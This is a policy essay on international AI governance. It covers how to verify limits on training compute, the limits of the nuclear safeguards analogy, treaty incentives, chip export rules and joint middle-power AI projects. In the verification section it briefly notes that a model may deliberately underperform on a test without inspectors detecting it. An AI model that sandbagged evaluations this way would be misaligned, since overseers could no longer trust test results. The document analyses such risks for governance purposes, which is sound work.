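The trusted hardware could be the AI chip itself. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support "confidential computing", which lets one party run agreed code on another's data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, where they inspected the code together and then ran it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks regulators could use this approach at scale now for commercial models. But the demonstration involved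 a company and an institute that already tests the company's models. Harack doubts that current confidential computing would withstand a serious attack by the United States or China, and an agreement between those two would have to be designed on the assumption that one would happen.

The alternative is separate recording equipment attached to the network. Both governments could inspect a simple device more easily than an advanced chip, which nobody can examine completely without destroying it. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that such equipment might take as little as several months of focused work. Almost a year later, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but only as a schematic design. Progress has been slower than the optimistic estimate, probably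 because few people have worked on the equipment.

Another difficulty is that the inspecting government will want to keep its test questions secret, as in joint testing, so the developer has to trust that the hidden test code is not copying its model. Harack and colleagues suggest research on "meta-evaluations", which would show that a private test does what its owner claims, but they concede that these may never be perfect. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which inspectors could not detect from the records.

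Some proposals would prevent large training runs instead of recording them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests limiting how quickly chips can exchange data, so that they could run existing models but not train large new ones. This approach is appealingly simple, but it would work only as long as training needs fast connections between chips.

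### Where the comparison with nuclear safeguards fails

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's declarations with the material they find, and use cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines what each of the agency's tools might offer for AI. The method of tracking a scarce physical input carries over well, with chips in place of uranium.

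After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had hidden nuclear sites. The IAEA then began to consider intelligence from governments, while keeping its own ability to check it. An AI inspectorate that looked only at declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's earlier mistake.

The comparison breaks down at several points:

- Nuclear work can leave particles that inspectors find later. A finished training run leaves nothing in the soil, and its owner can delete the files.
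- A country that moves uranium to a secret site has less of it at the declared one. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original where it was.
- The amount of enriched uranium that a bomb needs changes little. If a better algorithm achieves the same capability with a tenth of the computing, about 3,200 of the example's chips can do in 90 days what used to take 32,000, and a limit of 10^26 operations no longer catches the dangerous run.
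- States developed nuclear technology first. Private companies lead in AI, and they have commercial secrets to protect as well as national ones.

The political difference is a bigger problem than any of these. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. For AI, the countries that most need inspecting are the United States and China, which are both exempt from that requirement as nuclear powers. The nuclear powers also share an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the United States and China each want to know what the other's best AI laboratories can do. An IAEA for AI that inspected Singapore and Brazil but exempted the United States and China would be easy to negotiate, but it would do little to verify the sample promise.

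### How the variety of developers changes the task

Verification is easiest when a few companies train models in a few enormous buildings. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers may instead spread a training run over many smaller collections of hardware, like the 33 small sites in the earlier example, to avoid registration and monitoring. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to methods that need so little communication between sites that each site's activity resembles ordinary computing. These methods would also weaken the draft treaty's limits on connections between chips.

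Spreading a run across sites hides it less effectively when the sites are declared. Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of small jobs. If a developer splits a run into 1,000 jobs and inspectors examine 1 percent of all jobs, they have a more than 99.9 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. Even if they recognise only a tenth of the pieces they examine, the chance of detection is about 63 percent. Sampling cannot cover sites that inspectors do not know about, so runs in small undeclared data centres are harder to detect.

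When a developer rents computing, it is unclear who should report the run. A Kazakh company could buy 3 × 10^25 operations from each of four cloud providers, in the United States, China, the Emirates and France. No provider would see a run above the limit, but the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers share information to catch this. Alibaba and Amazon would presumably hesitate to show each other their customer lists, so a third party would have to add up the figures. The promise should also apply to both the country where the developer is based and the countries where the chips are, because otherwise each government could say that another was responsible for the run.

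Locally adapted models are a different problem because fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training. If the limit counts only new operations, a group that removes the safeguards from Kimi K3 will never come near it. If the limit also counts the operations that went into the base model, it may cover every university and hobbyist who alters a large model, and no inspectorate could handle that many. It would be more practical to verify the original training run and require tests that assume somebody will remove the safeguards. This places the burden on Moonshot AI or Alibaba, which inspectors can find, rather than on their users.

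Some states also treat the content of models as secret. China might not want foreigners to see how its companies train models to handle political questions, and the Pentagon would not want Chinese inspectors examining a military model. The number of operations in a training run is less sensitive than the model it produces, so governments could verify the limit on operations before they agree on how to verify the tests. For military computing, Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centres in containers. Inspectors could check these and monitor them electronically after the army moves them to an undisclosed location.

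Even a perfect system for detecting large training runs would not see:

- movements and small companies that fine-tune downloaded models
- people who only run such models, perhaps for an attack
- national projects that train small models from scratch.

The last group adds little to catastrophic risk, but the first two matter a lot if strong open-weight models are already dangerous. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left the detection of unauthorised use to future work, and two years later *Beyond Training* still found that many small deployments could together rival a large one while each remained undetectable. For open-weight models, it falls back on governing the hardware they run on, which does little to stop someone with a few ordinary machines. Ideological developers other than xAI are mostly in these undetectable groups because they rarely have tens of thousands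 of chips.

### Certifying governments instead of inspecting companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries rather than companies, so governments could avoid sending inspectors into a rival's laboratories. Each government would supervise its own developers according to common minimum standards. The body would check whether the country's laws meet those standards and whether its regulator enforces them. Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries without a certificate. The model comes from the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering.

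As an example, they sketch three kinds of licence that a certified country would have to require:

- A licence to develop and release any model that uses more than a set amount of computing, for instance 10^24 operations. The developer would describe its data, methods and hardware to the regulator beforehand, and the developer or a third party would assess the risks.
- A licence for companies that train such models, which would depend on their security and past conduct.
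- A licence for data centres above a certain size, for instance 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for every chip, refuse unlicensed customers and report large training runs.

Each of the 33 sites in the earlier example would fall just below the last threshold. Trager and colleagues anticipate this and suggest that regulators also look at the distance between chips and the speed of their connections.

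The main advantage of having each country inspect its own companies is that it protects their secrets. Trager and colleagues describe the national regulator as a "firewall" between its companies and the international body. American officials would examine Anthropic and Chinese officials would examine Alibaba, so neither company would have to show its code to the other country's government. A smaller country that cannot afford an expert regulator could ask the international body to monitor its companies directly. This might suit Kenya, which has policies on AI testing but no binding law.

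The firewall also blocks evidence of cheating. If the White House wanted an American company to exceed the limit in secret, the American regulator would be well placed to help hide it, and the certifiers would see only what the regulator showed them. Certification therefore works well against carelessness by governments but poorly against deliberate cheating. Trager and colleagues would let suspicious governments do their own checks in other countries, but they expect this to be controversial, and it would bring back the rival inspectors that certification is supposed to avoid.

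The scheme also covers only civilian AI, as Trager, Kreps and Harack make clear in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, so a government could escape it by moving a forbidden run into a military programme. In 2023 it was reasonable to expect the worst risks to appear first in commercial models, and this may still be true, but governments will be more tempted to use the exemption as their armies rely more on AI. The proposal's other weakness is that a good standard can reveal secrets, because setting a sensible computing limit may require knowledge of the latest algorithms. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would presumably rather deal with a familiar regulator than with foreign inspectors.

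A certifier would have little to check at present. Schwab and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 middle-power jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, but only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical trigger based on the model itself. The other 15 define it through a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Most of these governments would have to rewrite their rules before anyone could check whether they enforce a limit of 10^24 or 10^26 operations.

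### Middle powers as brokers

The United States and China might trust a third country's regulators even if they do not trust each other's. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that technologically capable countries between the two powers, which it calls "technological swing states", can gain influence by certifying AI systems and translating between rival sets of rules. Even developers cannot fully explain how their models reach an answer, Tran notes, so regulators rely on audits and certificates. This gives power to countries whose audits others trust.

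The three cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea delays and hedges. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, South Korea won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore cooperates with each power on particular subjects, and industry groups have adopted its framework for AI governance as a template. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion from security towards development and inclusion.

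These are cases of influence, and in none of them does a middle power certify an American model for China or a Chinese model for the United States. South Korea was protecting its own companies. India changed the wording of a declaration, which is useful for diplomacy but does not reveal the size of a training run. Tran acknowledges that three cases offer only an initial exploration, and does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence. The reasoning also has a gap. Washington does not know the size of Chinese training runs because China keeps them secret, and it still would not know if every model were perfectly explainable.

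A neutral certifier should be able to announce a violation by either power without being punished for it. South Korea does not meet this standard. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, it depends on the United States for security, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers. Exposure to both powers does not make a country neutral, because a certifier that either can punish will be tempted to overlook violations by both.

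India belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and is working more closely with Washington on semiconductors and defence technology, so China would probably not accept India's verdict on a Chinese laboratory. Singapore is the best of the three candidates because it has a reputation for careful auditing and has already brought Chinese and American researchers together. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large data centres there, and Singapore belongs to the international testing network that China has not joined. South Korea and Singapore also fund their own models, so Chinese and American developers might worry about showing their secrets to a competitor.

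A broker's neutrality would matter less if it only hosted the equipment used for checking. If Singapore hosted the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, Chinese and American engineers could inspect the equipment and code themselves, and the machines could send the results to both governments at the same time, so Singapore would not have to judge either side. Singapore could still close the centre under pressure from one government, so both would want a second centre in a country with different allies.

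## Incentives to join, and pressure on those who stay out

Even if cheating can be detected, governments still need a reason to sign an agreement. If a government makes its developers test their models, delay releases and admit inspectors, its own country bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Every government would therefore like the others to be careful while its own developers carry on as before.

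### When a treaty holds together

In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett worked out that a treaty with nobody to enforce it is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

This is a demanding condition. Suppose there are twenty similar states. Strict safety rules cost a state 10 and make each of the twenty, including the state itself, safer by 2. No state adopts the rules alone, because it would pay 10 for a gain of 2. If all twenty adopted them, each would gain 40 and pay 10. But a treaty would not get that far:

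- With four members, each gains 8 and pays 10, so they abandon the rules.
- With five members, each gains 10 and pays 10. If one leaves, the other four abandon the rules, so leaving brings no advantage.
- With six members, each gains 12 and pays 10, a net gain of 2. But a member that leaves still gains 10 from the five that carry on, and pays nothing. It therefore leaves.

The treaty settles at five members, which only break even, while fifteen outsiders each gain 10 without contributing. Barrett concluded more generally that treaties with no outside enforcer tend to attract few members when full cooperation would achieve the most.

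This example treats safety as a sum. For a weakest-link danger, such as models that help with biological weapons, the last state to join closes the last gap, so it may gain far more than 2 by joining. Such a treaty is hard to start, but it is easier to bring in the last states. It can still fail if the last state does not fear the danger. The others may then have to pay it to join, as rich countries helped pay for smallpox vaccination in poor ones.

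### Clubs and a rule for joining

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015. Member countries would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, treaties without penalties achieved almost nothing, while small tariffs were enough to sustain a large club.

An AI club would also need to reserve something valuable for its members or penalise outsiders. A state has reason to join if

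own safety gain + members-only benefits + penalties avoided > cost of joining

The first term covers only the extra safety from the state's own decision, since the state will benefit from other countries' caution anyway.

If the cost stays at 10 and the safety gain at 2, but members also get access to chips and models worth 9, the total benefit is 11, so the state joins. In the twenty-state example, every state would now join, whatever the others did.

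If a second supplier offers 6 of that 9 without conditions, the state can have the 6 without joining, so the club's offer is worth only 3 more. The total falls to 5, and the state stays out. To win it back, the club would have to add penalties worth more than 5, reduce the burden of its duties by as much, or persuade the second supplier to set the same conditions. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporters of nuclear technology agreed on common conditions for sales through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included both the United States and the Soviet Union.

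Access is also worth less if it is unreliable. Suppose there is no second supplier, but the state believes there is a one-in-three chance that the club will cut it off even if the state keeps every promise. Access is then worth 6 on average, the total is 8, and the state stays out. With these numbers, the state joins only if it believes the chance is below one in nine.

The same rule applies to companies. Signing the EU's code of practice brings less scrutiny and smaller fines, and xAI evidently thought these benefits outweighed the duties in the safety chapter. But a club that does not check its members will attract some that do not intend to comply, because joining demands very little of a company that can sign and then do nothing.

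### What suppliers can offer or withhold

| Lever | Who controls it | Nearest substitute | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States, with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Chinese or smuggled chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Access to frontier models | A few American companies and their government | Open-weight models, many of them Chinese | Users who need only a fairly good model lose little |
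| Cloud computing | Mostly American companies | Local or Chinese data centres | Customers can hide their owners or split their orders |
| Access to a market | Large economies, such as the EU | Other markets | People can download a model that its developer does not sell there |
| Training for officials and engineers | Any country with experts | Courses from another country | Worth little to a state with its own experts |
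| Finance | Rich governments and development banks | Money from other governments | Hard to recover once spent |

### The chip rule of November 2026

Earlier American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but not from using them. As A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, Chinese companies could rent capacity in foreign data centres, including some in South-East Asia. The US Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule released on 16 November 2026.

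Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies based in China, or another country under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits TechCrunch for the figure.

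This limit is strict because, at the speeds assumed in the last section, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could try to rent slightly fewer than 750 chips from each of 43 operators, which would give it the roughly 32,000 it needs to finish in 90 days. The rule treats data centres that share work as one, so this would be illegal without a licence, but each operator would have to find out about the others.

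The industry is responsible for much of the enforcement. Under the rule, a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if the data centre it supplies will not provide information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

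American export controls on advanced chips resemble a club in how they treat whole countries. Suppliers need a licence to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely to reach unauthorised users. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Commerce Department will consider how well each country enforces export controls and how closely it cooperates with American enforcement. The department may also punish a country that tolerates evasion, for example with import restrictions.

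A government can therefore earn easier access to chips by policing them, without having to make AI safer. None of these criteria mentions testing models or reporting incidents, but they include American national security, which is broad enough that officials could ask for both.

Foreign governments may still see the rule as trade policy. An American company in Singapore can receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the sale, while a Singaporean competitor needs one. In publicizing the rule, BIS (2026), the bureau that issued it, also promises to promote "the global adoption of American technology". The rule affects allies too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips that do not already have American approval.

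There is a little evidence that pressure of this kind works. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The minister cannot have been reacting to the final text, but the industry had long expected a rule. Inspectors checking a limit on training runs would also want figures on chip imports and power use.

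### What the June suspension bought

The June order to Anthropic was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order led to some concessions. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* also reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, initially limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners the administration had approved.

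These concessions came from American companies, which could not easily escape their own government's authority. The order gained no concessions from foreign governments because it did not require any. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* reports that Indian agencies and companies had received early access to Mythos that same month. They lost it regardless of their conduct, and could not regain it by promising to behave better. In terms of the joining rule, the order made American access less reliable without attaching any duty to it.

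### Export packages, Pax Silica and the Chinese alternative

The American export packages of chips, cloud services and models would be a natural place to add safety duties. A buyer could get financing and assured supply if it agreed to test the models it trains on the hardware and to report serious incidents. However, American financing bodies such as the Export-Import Bank are hard to use effectively to promote the country's technology, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a workshop held five days after the June order. The memo also reports that many people doubt the government can run such a complex programme.

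Pax Silica is an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, from minerals to models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that tells governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July and which offers members training. Kazakhstan had joined both. Reuters could not find out whether the State Department would send the letter.

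A state that benefits from both suppliers, as Kazakhstan presumably does, has less reason to join if it must choose between them. The draft never names China, so American officials could also apply it to a safety agreement among middle powers.

In the earlier example, Chinese open-weight models are the second supplier. Brookings notes that they give governments close to frontier capability at very little extra cost. They come with no duty to test anything, and nobody can withdraw a copy. After the June order, Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged his government to get organisations using smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026).

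The further these models lag behind the frontier, the less they weaken a club. If access to the frontier becomes worth 15 while the Chinese alternative stays at 6, the club's advantage is 9 and the state joins again. The alternative may be just as good as a frontier model for translating tax forms but worse for finding flaws in a bank's software.

China could also attach safety conditions of its own, and its officials are reportedly considering limits on foreign use of its best models. If both powers set the same conditions, no supplier near the frontier would offer models without conditions, except perhaps a European one. But a joint policy would apply only to future models, and China would have to stop publishing the weights of the most capable ones.

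### Sharing benefits in return for safety duties

A supplier can also offer new benefits for accepting safety duties, without threatening to remove old ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, by promising help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined incentives and pressure. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they also set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China and India joined soon afterwards, and eventually every country did. But the cost of joining was low because industry found affordable substitutes, while a government that agrees to delay a frontier model has no similar substitute.

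Stanford FSI considers a similar bargain for AI, in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. It sees three obstacles. First, other governments do not trust American guarantees. Second, the bargain works best for countries with something to offer, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy, and it is unclear how poorer states could make the United States keep its promises. Third, governments in much of the world worry more about jobs and dependence than about catastrophic risk.

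The difference in priorities may be the easiest obstacle to overcome. A government that doubts AI will cause a catastrophe can still want a strong model to find security flaws in its hospitals' computer systems. The supplier could require the government to guard the model well and report misuse, which are reasonable conditions for sharing any hacking tool. The government would join to get access to the model, even if it expected no safety benefit for itself.

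Trust is harder to create. A contract could require notice before any suspension and limit the grounds for it. An American president could still override the contract for security reasons, so a cautious buyer would want something it could withhold in return. Stanford FSI suggests critical minerals or access to a large market, but warns that such leverage may work only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere.

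### Whether control of supply buys compliance

Supporters of export controls believe a state will accept conditions if it cannot get chips or models anywhere else. Critics reply that each time a supplier uses this leverage, more states decide to build their own systems, and the supplier eventually has nothing left to withhold.

The supporters' best evidence is chips. After four years of American controls, Chinese companies were still renting American chips abroad, which suggests that Chinese chips were worse or scarcer. Even projects meant to reduce dependence need American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

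The reaction to the June order was milder than the headlines suggested. The EU joined Pax Silica later the same month, after France dropped its initial opposition. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes a researcher who finds that most European businesses still put performance ahead of sovereignty. But the article appeared while the suspension was still in force, some of its examples predate the order, and companies need longer than three weeks to change suppliers.

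The critics can point to India and China, though neither case shows what would have happened without the restrictions. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*, an opinion article, argues that India developed its own technology each time others denied it theirs, beginning with the nuclear restrictions that followed its 1974 test. China now has models close to the frontier despite the chip controls, but it would probably have built strong models with unlimited Nvidia chips too, perhaps sooner. The evidence that allies resist being controlled is clearer. In 2025 the Trump administration gave up enforcing the previous administration's worldwide chip rule amid protests from partner governments and industry.

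A country that wants to build its own model may also lack the computing power and money to do so. Paras Chopra, who runs an Indian AI laboratory, called building a model like Fable "a compute and funding game", and experts told Financial Express that India would need tens of billions of dollars to compete. CNAS's count of sovereign AI projects cannot settle the matter yet, because its latest figures only run to the end of June 2026.

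Both sides are probably right about different products. A ministry can replace an American model with a Chinese one within weeks, so the threat to cut off models soon loses its force. Replacing American chips takes many years, and a state that responds to a model suspension by training its own model will need more chips and may become more dependent on the United States for a while. Washington would be wise to save the threat to cut off models for something important.

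The suppliers asked foreign governments either for help against chip smuggling or for nothing, so these cases don't show whether control of supply can be used to get those governments to adopt safety measures.

### A coalition to deter superintelligence

The United States and China control most of these levers, and their companies are also the most likely to build the most dangerous systems. One proposal would have middle powers put pressure on them instead. It is a binding treaty to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of the word and not the White House's. It would work in stages:

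1. Governments sign, but their obligations begin only when the signatories have at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them.
3. If an outsider's research crosses an agreed red line, all members impose the penalty set for that line. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.
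4. In the most extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Any state could escape the penalties by joining a system of verified limits on AI research. As the coalition grew, the disadvantages of staying out would grow too. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. According to the proposal, the last holdouts would probably follow.

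Delaying the obligations until enough countries have joined is sensible, because no government has to confront the United States or China alone. Acting together would also make it harder for either superpower to single out one member for retaliation. The Paris climate agreement similarly took effect only after at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined.

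The threshold is nevertheless hard to reach. On rough current figures, the EU and India together would just meet it. Without India, even the EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Indonesia combined would fall short on population. India lost access to Mythos under the June order just after gaining it, and it wants more frontier AI, so persuading it to boycott American models would be hard.

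Countries that join also risk retaliation. Brookings expects that even a modest effort by middle powers to build their own capacity might lead Washington to restrict advanced chips or use its security alliances as pressure. An embargo would provoke far more retaliation. The coalition would have some leverage, because Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines and memory that American companies need. But Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

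Barrett's condition also creates a free-rider problem within the coalition. Each member would gain by letting the others enforce an embargo while its own companies kept trading. South Korea would be under strong pressure to do so because its biggest chipmakers have factories in China. The treaty would need penalties for members that fail to punish outsiders, and someone would have to enforce those penalties too.

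The coalition would also have to know when someone had crossed a red line. Inspectors cannot yet verify what data centres are computing even in a country that cooperates, let alone how much of its AI research a secretive company has automated. Members who disagreed about the evidence would be unlikely to act together.

The self-defence clause is the most dangerous part. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would accept that training a model counts as an armed attack. The two most likely targets also have nuclear weapons, so a threat to attack them would either not be believed or risk the sort of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

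The case for these measures assumes that whoever first automates AI research will gain a permanent lead. If rivals instead keep catching up within months, the case for economic isolation is much weaker. But a superpower that thinks it is close to winning a permanent lead may accept almost any temporary hardship, and the proposal acknowledges that sanctions may then be too weak. It therefore depends on governments making large sacrifices early, when the evidence for the danger is least convincing.

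### Developers that no government represents

A movement that fine-tunes models to express its doctrine has no ministry to sign a treaty and may have no leader who can make promises for its members. The joining rule can still apply if the movement has an organised core. A religious group might accept tests of its models in return for free computing power and expert help, especially if a dangerous model would embarrass it. People who object to safeguards on principle will not accept this offer.

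To put pressure on developers who stay out, governments have to rely on the state where the developers live, the companies that rent them computers, and the websites that distribute their models. Each one's options change once a model's weights are public.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Require tests, forbid the release, fine or prosecute | Prosecute the developers and people who misuse the model |
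| Compute provider | Check customers, refuse or report suspicious work | Refuse to run the model |
| Model-hosting site | Require tests, limit who can download | Remove the model and any copies on its own site |

A host state has the most power, but only over people it can identify and reach. A project with contributors in ten countries can continue in one even if the other nine forbid it. A treaty could help by requiring each government to apply the same rules to everyone in its territory, including movements it likes. Even a determined state may act too late. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad, American officials investigated him for about three years. People all over the world had copies by the time the officials closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

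Compute providers can stop a large training run, and the November chip rule already requires many of them to find out who owns their customers. Fine-tuning is much harder to notice. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 operations. Eight of the chips in the earlier example could do this in under four hours, while the chip rule's limit is equivalent to 750 chips. A provider that investigated every job of that size would have to investigate many universities and ordinary businesses, and a group that owned eight chips would not need a provider.

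Hosting sites can act faster than courts. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an online forum notorious for racist abuse, but people who had already copied it kept sharing it elsewhere. Sites would do more good by holding back the most capable models until someone had tested them, although a developer in a hurry could publish on a site with weaker checks.

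After a model is published, nobody can recall every copy, make users install a fix or see what they run on their own machines. Governments can still make some harms more difficult. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, which helps regardless of which AI model a customer used, or whether they used one at all.

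## Building advanced AI jointly among middle powers

The United States and China control most of the incentives described in the last section. A middle power that wants to depend on neither could build its own frontier model, but none can easily afford to. Several governments could instead pool their computers, researchers and money. One or two large projects would then replace many small ones, and the governments could agree at the start on a single set of safety rules for every project.

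Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a laboratory that combines public computing power with private investment. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Other governments still prefer national champions. Canada, for example, is investing $1.6 billion in a single company, Cohere, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports.

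### The Blueprint and its five grounds

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) makes a detailed case for a joint project. It calls the potential members "AI bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent, data and computing power but cannot sustain frontier development alone.

The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, based on a database of computing clusters that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Its figures for October 2025 are the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the United States, 231,000 for China, and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined. The database can't include clusters that nobody has found, so the shares are probably more reliable than the totals.

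Abecassis and colleagues think a joint effort is feasible on five grounds:

- Computing power. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already has 24,000 chips, and they expected five European "gigafactories" to provide more than 100,000 each by 2027.
- Talent. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.
- Data. Most training text is public, but expert labelling is expensive, and members could share the cost.
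- Research bets. The project could look for better methods instead of matching American spending.
- Demand for reliability. Companies in high-value industries want AI they can control and trust, and countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to sell it.

The first two grounds are weaker than they look. The European Commission opened its tender for the gigafactories only on 30 July 2026, and Brookings reports that the earliest are not expected to operate until about mid-2028. The talent figure includes people who work abroad, such as a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years. Citations are also a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, since much of the knowledge required is secret.

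The proposed organisation would have a few core sites, fewer than it has members. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff and receive licensing rights in return, perhaps in proportion to what they put in. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to appointed managers.

Abecassis and colleagues offer much less on safety. They treat responsible development as a goal and a way to attract researchers, and hope that other laboratories will copy it to compete for staff. But they propose no danger threshold or compulsory tests, and do not say who could stop a training run. They leave many such choices to the founding members, which is understandable in a short memo, but it means that the common safety rules, the main attraction of a joint project for international governance, still have to be written.

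### What members could pool

Pooling money makes sense for training because a training run costs the same however many countries share the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027. Seven countries could split that at $400 million each, but each would still pay to run the model for its own users.

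The next table compares what members have or plan with what one American developer may need. The last row is Leicht's estimate of the build-out one major American laboratory has already scheduled.

| Source of computing power | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G7 countries other than the United States | 79,000 H100 equivalents | October 2025 |
| Japan's Noetra | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | Planned |
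| EFAI | 100 million chip-hours a year | Under study |
| Five European gigafactories | At least 500,000 chips | From about mid-2028 |
| One major American laboratory | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips | Over four years |

EFAI's 100 million hours equal about 11,400 chips running all year. At the speeds assumed in the section on verification, those chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in that time. That is enough for one run just above California's threshold for a frontier model, with little left for experiments. The 79,000 chips could finish a 10^26 run in about 37 days, but a run ten times larger would take about a year. The chips also belong to many owners who are already using them.

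The chips in the table differ in speed, and Leicht admits that his numbers might be "off by a lot". But his 3 million chips are 38 times the G7 figure, and Blackwell chips are faster than H100s, so the gap would still be large even if his numbers were far off.

According to Leicht, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one of xAI's computing clusters. The first phase of EFAI, at a little over €1 billion, equals about one month of that rent.

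### Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company modelled on the European aircraft maker. France and Germany created Airbus, and Britain and Spain later joined, because none of their aircraft industries could compete alone with Boeing. Each country specialised, with Britain making the wings and Spain the tail sections.

In the AI version, each country would choose a company or laboratory to take part, such as Mistral or Japan's RIKEN. Together they would pre-train a base model and sell access to it under one brand. Each would then adapt the model to its own language and culture, and run it in local data centres.

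Tan and colleagues would start with two to four laboratories. A team of ten could produce a first product in three months, using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing time. They think starting with a $2 billion frontier model would be a mistake, since the world already has good open models that few people use. They also oppose permanent national quotas and want a plan for closing the company if it fails. Their proposal is more realistic than the Blueprint about the first year, but much vaguer about how the company would later reach the frontier.

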